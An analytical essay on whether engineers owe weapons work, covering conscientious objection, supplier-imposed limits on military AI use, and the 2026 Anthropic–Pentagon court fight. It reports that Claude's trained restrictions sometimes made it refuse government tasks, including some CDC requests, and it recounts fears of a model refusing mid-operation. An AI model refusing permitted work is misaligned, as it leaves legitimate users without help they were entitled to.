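But a country doesn't have to copy every weapon its rivals build. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against them three years later and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States stayed out of that race, and few people now think it should have joined. It could stay out safely partly because it had nuclear weapons, so restraint may not always be safe. Still, the example shows that a rival's weapon is a reason to have some defence against it, which need not be the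 same weapon. An engineer who accepts everything Palantir says about China might still work on jamming enemy drones and refuse to work on software that picks out people as targets.

Powerful weapons are safer with a democracy than with an autocracy, because voters can remove a government, courts can restrain it, and newspapers can report what it has bombed. But democracies can still do great harm. An elected government used Szilard's atomic bomb on two cities, and most Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Voters also can't easily look up many of the Pentagon's newer agreements, which makes those agreements hard for them to control.

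Luckey draws a stronger conclusion from democracy. Fortune (2026) reported in March his view that choices about whom to arm should stay "in the hands of the people", and that a defence company which substitutes its own judgment for the government's is asking for a "corporatocracy". This is a real concern about very large firms, but it doesn't show that individual engineers owe the government their skills. Elected representatives could pass a law obliging engineers to build weapons, and they haven't. An engineer who declines the work is using a freedom that they have left in place, and that engineers in some rival states can't count on having.

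### From defending a country to arming it

Even someone who owes a contribution to national defence may be able to choose its form. Engineers can protect hospitals and power stations from cyberattack, improve air-raid warnings, or design better prosthetic limbs for wounded soldiers. Karp and Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley has neglected medicine and education along with defence, so by their own account a programmer who leaves an advertising company to work on vaccines has repaid some of the debt. To establish a duty to build weapons, they would have to show that the country's shortage of weapons engineers is worse than its shortage of engineers for this other work.

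The argument that Marines need good rifles is stronger than the argument that engineers owe their country a debt. A Marine didn't choose the war, and refusing to equip her may get her killed without affecting the politicians who sent her. This gives engineers a strong reason to supply body armour, ambulances and mine detectors. But a rifle also kills people on the other side, and if they are defending their homes against an unjust invasion, it is hard to see why the Marine's safety should count and theirs shouldn't. Palantir wants the commitment to troops to be "unflinching" while the debate about the war goes on, which in practice means that an engineer who concludes that the war is wrong should keep supplying it.

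The duty to do a fair share can't justify building weapons for an unjust war. A family protected by a dyke owes work on the dyke, but it owes nothing towards a raid on the next village, even if the same council organised both and a majority voted for the raid. Galliott makes public approval central, and says that politicians, not designers, are responsible for a war the public doesn't endorse. But the public can endorse an unjust war, and more than one group can be responsible for it.

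Exports raise a similar difficulty. Luckey has said the United States should be a "world gun store" that arms its allies, which could keep American troops out of other countries' wars. Anduril has helped arm Ukraine, and an engineer might have good moral reasons to help Ukrainians, but these come from the Ukrainians' need and not from any debt to the United States. A debt to one's own country also doesn't create a duty to supply every government it approves as a customer.

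Many engineers don't find out who the customers are until after they have started. Sarah Lazare interviewed several in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an article sympathetic to their protests. Shaad Hussain joined Cisco, which makes networking equipment, to work on a product for hospitals and universities. He later learned that the company supplied the Israeli military, and couldn't find out whether his own product was included. Even if Hussain owes the United States his skills, it is hard to see how that obligation could extend to work for another country's military.

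A large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff were born abroad, and some are not citizens. An Indian programmer in California enjoys the same protection as her American neighbours, so the argument from fair shares applies to her while she lives there, and she pays taxes for that protection. But she can't vote, so it is strange to tell her that the weapons are under her democratic control. Export rules may also bar her from the work. A British researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could owe something to Britain's defence, and perhaps to NATO's, without owing anything to an American campaign in which Britain takes no part.

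### Conscientious objection

Many democracies let conscripts refuse to fight if killing is against their conscience. Germany's constitution forbids the state to force anyone into armed war service against their conscience, and for decades young Germans who refused had to do civilian service instead, often in hospitals and nursing homes. If a state can excuse a conscript from fighting, it seems inconsistent to condemn an engineer for turning down a weapons job that no law requires her to take.

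In 1981 the US Supreme Court decided a case close to the engineer's. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, worked in a foundry that made sheet steel. When his employer closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made tank turrets, he resigned, and the state refused him unemployment benefit. The court ruled in his favour. Thomas had said that he was willing to produce steel that might end up in weapons, but not to make the turrets themselves, and the court declined to decide whether his line was reasonable. An AI researcher who will train a general language model but won't adapt it to rank targets is drawing much the same line. The ruling protected Thomas's benefits but not his job.

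Engineers who object today have little such protection. Lazare reports that Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr in October 2024, the day after he organised a campus vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and that Cisco dismissed Hussain after he interrupted its chief executive on stage. Both men lost their jobs after protesting, which is different from quietly asking for another project. A firm that wanted to treat objectors as democracies treat conscripts who object would let them transfer without penalty.

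In the United States, conscripts can be exempted as conscientious objectors only if they oppose all war. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1971 that opposing one particular war, in that case Vietnam, is not enough. Forge would qualify more easily than an engineer who would gladly work for Ukraine but not for Israel. This seems morally backwards, since the second engineer has looked at the facts of each war. The rule is mostly practical, because draft boards can't easily tell a considered judgment about one war from a wish to stay at home. An employer moving someone to another team faces much less of that difficulty.

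A defender of Karp's view could accept all this and still object to what Google did in 2018. Conscientious objection works because most people don't object, but when a company gives up a contract, it decides for its willing employees as well as the unwilling ones. If a handful of companies employ most of the people with a rare skill, the country may lose the use of that skill altogether. The defender's point is fair, and it gives a company reason to let willing staff do the work if the work is justified, but it doesn't oblige any employee to join them.

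### Leaving the work to the less scrupulous

Galliott worries that if responsible companies withdraw, a "less reputable manufacturer" may take up the task and leave out safeguards they would have built in. His argument concerns how well the work will be done, not just whether someone else will do it. A team without anyone who worries about civilians is less likely to notice that its software mistakes ambulances for army trucks.

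The argument depends on whether careful people can change anything by staying. Galliott thinks responsible manufacturers can let designers build in limits or turn down certain projects without fear of reprimand. Some firms may do this. Lazare reports that Cisco employees who objected to the company's business with the Israeli military wrote an open letter, emailed the chief executive and raised the matter on company calls. In March 2025 the company banned discussion of the "Middle East conflict" in company-wide forums. An engineer in that position would be lending her skill to the project without being able to improve it. Anyone considering a job for Galliott's reason should first ask whether people in that role have ever delayed or changed a product.

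### Ukraine, a NATO state and an authoritarian state

The case for a duty to do weapons work is strongest in Ukraine. An engineer in Kyiv knows from experience that the threat is real, and she has skills to help that very few other people have. The army keeps needing new guidance software to cope with Russian jamming. Her burden is far lighter than a conscript's, and because Ukraine exempts many arms workers from mobilisation, building drones may keep her or a colleague from being sent to fight. If anyone has a duty to do weapons work, she does, although she could meet it by working on jammers or mine clearance if those were as badly needed.

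Poland is not at war, but it borders both Ukraine and Russia, and its engineers have good reason to think it may be attacked next. Their duty is weaker than that of Ukrainian engineers because Poland has more time and its allies have promised to help. The United States has an even weaker claim on its engineers, at least as far as fair shares go. It is protected by two oceans, has the largest military budget in the world and has firms competing for its contracts. It has also recently used its AI targeting software in a campaign against Iran rather than against an invader. Karp could reply, correctly, that Poland and Ukraine are safer because American weapons exist. This gives American engineers a reason to help that doesn't depend on what Silicon Valley owes the Pentagon.

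The argument depends on a just cause, as the case of an authoritarian state shows. Russia also protects its residents from invasion, but a Russian engineer doesn't owe his government better drones for attacking Kharkiv, so benefiting from protection can't be enough to create a duty to build weapons. Yet a lack of democracy doesn't always cancel the duty. Soviet engineers under Stalin's dictatorship surely had good reason to improve the country's tanks in 1942, because they were helping to stop a war of extermination. But they had no means of influencing how the government used its tanks afterwards, and when it sent tanks into Budapest in 1956, they couldn't vote it out or safely object.

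## The view that firms may supply armed forces, and the quarrel over who sets the limits

A firm in a democracy can turn down military work, or accept it and write its objections into the contract. Most of the large AI firms now agree that they may supply armed forces, but they disagree about whether a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows. One view is that the elected government alone decides how its forces use what they buy. The other is that a supplier may rule out some uses, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from another firm.

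The disagreement became a public fight in February 2026. Anthropic refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, won in one and lost in the other.

People usually call the disputed contract term "any lawful use". It lets the government use a product for every purpose the law allows. It doesn't permit crimes, so a commander who orders an attack on civilians still breaks the law of war. But the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners. The department later withdrew the advice, but until then a company that had sold the CIA software on these terms would have had no contractual ground to object.

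### The case for leaving the uses to the government

Democracies put elected civilians in charge of their armed forces so that the people with the weapons don't make policy. A general who thinks a lawful operation is a mistake can say so or resign, but can't forbid it. It would be strange to give a software supplier a power that generals lack. Voters, Congress and the courts can all restrain a president, but they have no comparable power over the chief executive of Anthropic, or over a supplier with worse judgment. If one company may forbid the use of its software in autonomous weapons, another with factories in China may forbid the use of its software to defend Taiwan.

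A private veto over military action is most dangerous during a battle. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to the waters around Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Even if he was right about the risk of escalation, a foreign businessman had decided whether a country under invasion could carry out an attack, and Ukrainian voters could not hold him to account.

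Armed forces also need to know that their equipment will work. Soldiers who train with a new tool tend to lose practice in the old method, so a tool that stops halfway through an operation can leave them worse off than if they had never had it. Gregory Katsas, the appeals judge who later wrote the ruling against Anthropic, took this worry seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

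Even a limit that never stops an operation makes more work for planners, who have to keep a substitute ready and work out what the limit means. A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" might or might not cover software that scans public posts for threats against a military base. An officer who has just received a threat doesn't have the month that lawyers could spend on that question in peacetime.

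Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that makes itself essential to a mission and then keeps control over lawful uses.

### The case for letting a supplier set limits

Sellers often attach conditions to sales, including sales to governments. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted the distribution of several of its drugs to keep American prisons from using them in executions. Capital punishment was lawful in those states, and voters there had elected governments that supported it. Pfizer controlled only the use of its own products. The states still decided whether to execute anyone, but they had to look for other drugs or methods.

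A supplier that limits the military use of its product can make the same argument. The president still commands the armed forces and can order any lawful operation, using whatever other firms will sell. Democracy gives the majority authority over what the army does, which is different from authority over what each company must make. This argument is much weaker when only one company can supply a capability, because its limit would then come close to being a veto. But Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

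The maker may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. Anthropic has watched its models fail in training and testing, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that they weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An aircraft manufacturer similarly tells an air force how fast a plane can fly before the wings are at risk, but it doesn't forbid a pilot to exceed that speed when a missile is behind him. Knowing a product's faults gives the maker a duty to warn, but justifying a prohibition takes a further argument. One such argument is that a pilot who exceeds the limit mostly endangers himself, whereas an unreliable autonomous weapon endangers people who never accepted the risk.

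Anthropic's objection to surveillance depends less on reliability. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought smartphone location data, including data on Americans, and did not think it needed a warrant. When only human analysts could study such records, most people were protected because the analysts had too little time to study everyone. A language model could read the records of millions and combine them with other data for sale. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), partly because they think existing law does too little to protect Americans from such surveillance.

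A defender of the Pentagon can reply that Congress should change the law. That is the best remedy, since it would bind every supplier and every agency. But it could take years, and companies have to decide what to sell in the meantime.

Suppliers' responsibility for misuse gives them another reason to set limits. Forge and Galliott, who disagree about nearly everything else in weapons design, both hold designers responsible for uses they could reasonably foresee. It would be unfair to blame a company for a foreseeable use while denying it any means of preventing that use. People can't get rid of moral responsibility just by signing a contract that assigns it to someone else, even if the government offers to take all the blame.

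### From a $200 million contract to a refusal

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts in Anthropic's San Francisco lawsuit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

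The terms for military users were already looser than those for civilians. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of making the Pentagon comply.

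In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions but expected officials to call the company in real time to request them. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it was a bad idea because commanders would have had to wait for a company's permission before acting, which is what critics of a private veto fear.

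On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use", in a section of his memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Less than a week earlier, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon before it took any action that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

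Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

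Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or exceed what the technology could safely do, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested.

### Ban, boycott and designation

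On 27 February Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

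Lin gave two examples of how far these orders reached in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, her first decision in the case. They would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company that used Claude to run a customer-service chatbot from being a defence contractor.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, relying on a four-page memorandum by Michael. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked it what the dispute meant for them.

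Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

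### Two laws with different definitions

Congress passed section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, the law at issue in the San Francisco case, after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The obvious case is an adversary who hides malicious code in a radio.

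The law in the Washington case is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and includes the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function, among other things. Congress required challenges under this law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

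Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The evidence also undermined Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models.

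Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no law authorised it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Neomi Rao. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. On one occasion, which Lin also discussed, the civilian version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

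The majority read "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, so neither word requires a bad motive. Katsas wrote that Anthropic may act with "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. He answered the evidence that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model by saying that the Pentagon will need newer versions, that Anthropic decides how to train them, and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".

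Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it. A rule against people who "steal, hide or otherwise remove" library books doesn't stop anyone from borrowing one. Similarly, she argued, a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions concerns people who deceive the buyer, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also thought the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, which would let the secretary use the law to dictate contract terms.

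The statute's wording gives the majority some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But if "manipulate" covers ordinary design and "deny" covers declining to allow a use, almost every software company meets the definition. Companies are then protected only by the secretary's duty to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and the majority reviewed that finding with considerable deference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's stated purpose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns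 a defence against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

### Where the courts really disagree

The two definitions of a supply chain risk explain only part of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted.

Both judges relied on the same two years of good relations. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without reprisal. He concludes that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing the contract term, not for its opinions. Lin points out that Anthropic's two limits were also in force throughout that time, while the Pentagon gave it clearances and praised its work. She concludes that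 the public criticism provoked the punishment and that the limits alone did not.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon began to demand a term it had previously done without. That makes Katsas more persuasive about why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude. Lin is more persuasive about the wider measures, since a worry about military software can't explain a ban at an arts agency. In his memorandum, Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which would be odd to include if the only problem was a contract clause. The government even argued in San Francisco that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting "any lawful use" would not have removed the risk.

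This last argument is weak because it applies to every supplier of language models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" when the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May. Nobody can yet tell from the code of any company's model how it will behave. Still, the Pentagon had some reason to look harder at Anthropic, which says openly that it trains Claude to follow a set of values. A company that thinks a use is wrong might train its next model to refuse it, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

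Lin thought it telling that Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which treats the company as essential, just before he called it a danger. The two positions can be consistent, because a supplier that an army can't trust is a greater risk if the army depends on it. But an official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying the software, or to tell it a week later that a deal was close. The Pentagon's actions fit better with a fear that Claude would refuse some tasks than with a fear that Anthropic would secretly attack it.

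The courts also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, and that the delay had not harmed Anthropic because Hegseth considered its objections and rejected them on 3 June. Lin saw no emergency, and the Pentagon's timetable supports her, since it allowed up to 180 days to remove the products.

### Where the case stands

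Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

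The designation stays in force unless judges suspend it or set it aside, so a new hearing alone would not lift it. By the last weeks of 2026, Anthropic had defeated one designation, but the other still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The government can appeal Lin's ruling, and either case could reach the Supreme Court.

### Declining to sell

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether a firm may refuse to sell, whether it may sell with limits, and whether the state may punish it for those limits. Both sides sometimes argue as if a single principle answered all three, but someone can consistently think that Anthropic was wrong to insist on its terms and that Hegseth was wrong to punish the company for them.

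Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that a firm may normally refuse to sell to a government. Suppose an agency wants software that uses purchased phone data to list everybody who attended a political protest, and its lawyers say this is lawful. A company that refuses the job wrongs nobody, because the government has no right to the company's help just because the work is legal.

A refusal is harder to justify when it costs lives. Suppose only one company makes software that detects attack drones early enough for soldiers to take cover. If the soldiers are defending their country against an invasion, the company should sell it, and its owners would deserve blame if they refused because they found the army distasteful. The state may also be entitled to compel the sale in a real emergency. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts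 needed for national defence and to fill them first. Openly using a law that Congress passed, and paying for the work, respects democratic control much better than threatening a company until it agrees. But it is unclear whether the act can force a company to retrain a model or give up its terms of use.

### Selling with limits

If the company may refuse to supply the protest software, it should presumably also be free to sell the agency a general language model on condition that nobody uses it to list protesters. The agency gets more from this than from a complete refusal. The condition would also protect people whom the law doesn't yet protect, and the agency can buy another model if it finds the condition unacceptable.

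A supplier's limit on how its product is used can be worse than a refusal to supply it, if soldiers come to rely on the product. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at an American frigate, the USS *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but it was on standby. No supplier's rule was to blame, but such a rule could have the same effect. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", read broadly, might cover a defensive gun that can fire at a piloted aircraft without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot. A supplier that imposed such a ban after the ship had sailed would put the crew in danger for the sake of its own principles.

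If the navy knows about the ban before it buys, it can fit a different system. So a limit is much easier to defend when the buyer knows about it in advance, has alternatives and time to switch to them, and can apply the limit without consulting the supplier. Musk's decision about Crimea fails this test because he made it in response to a particular attack. Anthropic's two limits do better because they had been in its terms from the start and several other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon. But they are weaker on clarity, and real-time requests for exceptions would have made that problem worse.

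The limits also differ in how much they hamper an army. An army can fight for a long time without mass surveillance of its own citizens, but it may find it much harder to do without autonomous defences against missiles and drones, which can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Anthropic could have reduced the risk to soldiers by explicitly exempting such defences, whatever it thought about machines that choose people to kill.

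### Punishing a supplier for its limits

A government that won't accept a limit can stop buying the product. It can also reasonably keep the product out of systems that other contractors build for it, since otherwise it would be bound indirectly by terms it had rejected. If Palantir builds a targeting system around Claude, for example, Anthropic's limits apply to that system too. This is the best argument for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being a saboteur.

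Hegseth's order to contractors had no such justification. A defence company that uses Claude to answer its customers' emails doesn't expose any soldiers to Anthropic's terms. The order could only pressure Anthropic or warn other suppliers what would happen to them. The same is largely true of Trump's ban at civilian agencies, although a president has more say over what those agencies buy than over what private companies do.

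The government can settle the terms with a supplier before it becomes dependent, and it can keep a second supplier. Someone might defend the warning on the grounds that soldiers may one day die if suppliers learn that they can build up the armed forces' dependence and then impose conditions. A harsh example could prevent those deaths, but the government's other steps can prevent them with less harm. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits for years, and OpenAI announced its own agreement at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

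The surveillance case shows the harm in allowing such punishment. If an agency wants a list of protesters and one company refuses, the agency has to find another that is willing, and each refusal gives reporters, legislators and the agency's own staff another chance to ask whether the project is right. If the agency can ruin the first company, the second has a strong reason to agree. The law would then be the only limit left on the government's use of AI, and both sides of the dispute have reason to think the law on this subject is out of date.

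## The view that weapons work is right in war and wrong in peace

Some people think the timing of weapons work matters more than the terms of a contract like Anthropic's, which limit what a customer may do with a product at any time. They hold that an engineer may build weapons while her country is fighting a just war but should stop when the war ends. Wiener, who did war work and later refused to help with missiles, roughly followed this rule. SEB, a large Swedish bank, moved in the opposite direction. It barred its funds from investing in arms makers in 2021, then let some of the funds invest in them again the following spring, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

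### What a war changes

Suppose an engineer in Kharkiv learns that Russian jammers have moved to a new frequency band, and that drones that flew well last month now crash. She knows who the enemy is, what the threat is and which brigade will get her fix, and soldiers will tell her within weeks whether it works. If she spends a month thinking it over, people the drones protect may die. Forge would object that the same fix may later be used in other wars.

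An engineer who designs an attack drone in peacetime knows far less about how it will be used than one who designs it during a war. She can't say whom her government will attack with it, or whether the cause will be just. Nobody dies if she works on prosthetic limbs that year instead. A rival country that hears about the drone may build its own, and her employer will probably look for customers abroad, because an army at peace doesn't order much.

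The worry about rivals is old. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) quotes Immanuel Kant, who called standing armies a "perpetual menace" because their readiness provokes other countries to arm too. The opposite advice, that whoever wants peace should prepare for war, goes back to the Roman writer Vegetius.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Warsaw, is the best-known example of someone who stopped weapons work because his reason for doing it had gone. He was working under the British physicist James Chadwick in Liverpool when Germany invaded Poland, where his wife still lived. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes his later statement that using his knowledge to make "an awesome weapon of destruction" was abhorrent to him. He did so because he feared a German bomb. According to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive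 that holds an interview with him, he thought the Allies needed their own bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In 1944 he followed Chadwick to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project was designing the American bomb.

That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, spent an evening at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In a 1985 essay, reprinted in part as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day on the Allied side, and Rotblat felt that Groves was betraying them. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also came to Rotblat's room to hear the morning BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about his worries over a nuclear arms race between East and West.

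Rotblat could also see how slowly the work was going. If the Americans needed so long, the Germans were unlikely to be ahead. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos answered with a thick dossier in which agents accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file included dates and conversations that Rotblat could easily show were false, and the chief admitted it was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, which weakened his position, so he agreed to tell people he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, moved into medical physics, and later helped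 found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to prevent nuclear war.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason and stayed after it no longer applied. He says the most common explanation for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He adds that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of the rest were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

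Rotblat's case doesn't support the line between war and peace, though people sometimes cite it that way. When he left the Manhattan Project, the Allies were still fighting Germany and Japan, and their cause was as just as it had been the year before. He had joined to deter Germany from using a bomb, and he left because Germany didn't have one. His evening with Groves also counts against the idea that people who work in wartime know how their government will use the result. Rotblat didn't think war improved anyone's judgment, including his own. "Our concepts of morality seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts," he wrote, and he couldn't promise that he would act differently another time.

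### Forge on wartime and peacetime research

Forge takes the wartime case more seriously than any other defence of weapons work. *Designed to Kill* (Forge 2013) gives wartime research its own chapter and covers commercial and peacetime research together in another. In *The Morality of Weapons Design and Development* (2018), he calls the needs of a just war the most plausible justification for designing weapons, and then rejects it. He again objects that nobody can estimate the harm a new design will do, so a country that designs weapons can no longer show that its war prevents more harm than it causes. He accepts that, on this reasoning, a country fighting a just war would stop fighting justly once it began weapons research.

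In the Second World War, British and American engineers developed the proximity fuse, a tiny radar that explodes a shell when it comes near an aircraft. It helped gunners in southern England shoot down the flying bombs that Germany was aiming at London. Armies have used such fuses in many wars since, some of them unjust, but it would be strange to say that the Allied cause became unjust when the engineers started work.

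Forge notices a small loophole in his argument, since people can sometimes predict the costs and benefits of a very short war fought by a coalition with overwhelming force. In *The Real Costs of War*, he replies that such a coalition doesn't need new weapons and wouldn't have time to design them. This reply is good for rifles and tanks but weaker for software, which a firm can rewrite and send to the front during a short war.

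Forge considers two possible justifications for peacetime weapons work, defence and deterrence, and thinks both fail because weapons outlast the circumstances they were built for. He writes of the nuclear arsenals, "The Cold War is over, but the weapons remain." His reasoning applies most strongly to commercial research. An engineer in a government laboratory at least knows which government she is working for, but Anduril pays for much of its own development and then looks for buyers, so its engineers may start on a drone before anybody knows who will buy it or in which war it will be used.

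### Supreme emergency

If designing weapons is normally wrong, an extreme threat might still excuse it. The American philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known argument like this, though his was about bombing rather than design. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* explains that Walzer thinks a state may set aside the usual rules of war if it is the victim of aggression and is close to a military defeat that would be catastrophic. He calls this situation a supreme emergency. His main example, which Bellamy also discusses in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, is Britain in 1940, when it had few ways to strike at Nazi Germany except by bombing its cities. He thought the emergency had passed by 1942, so he didn't excuse the later bombing, which killed most of the campaign's victims.

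Critics complain that the exception contradicts Walzer's other views, such as his condemnation of terrorism. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends it as consistent and "tightly cabined". Its limits matter because governments and their suppliers readily claim that there is an emergency. Sankar's "undeclared emergency" over China, for example, falls far short of Walzer's conditions, since nobody has attacked the United States and it is not about to lose a war.

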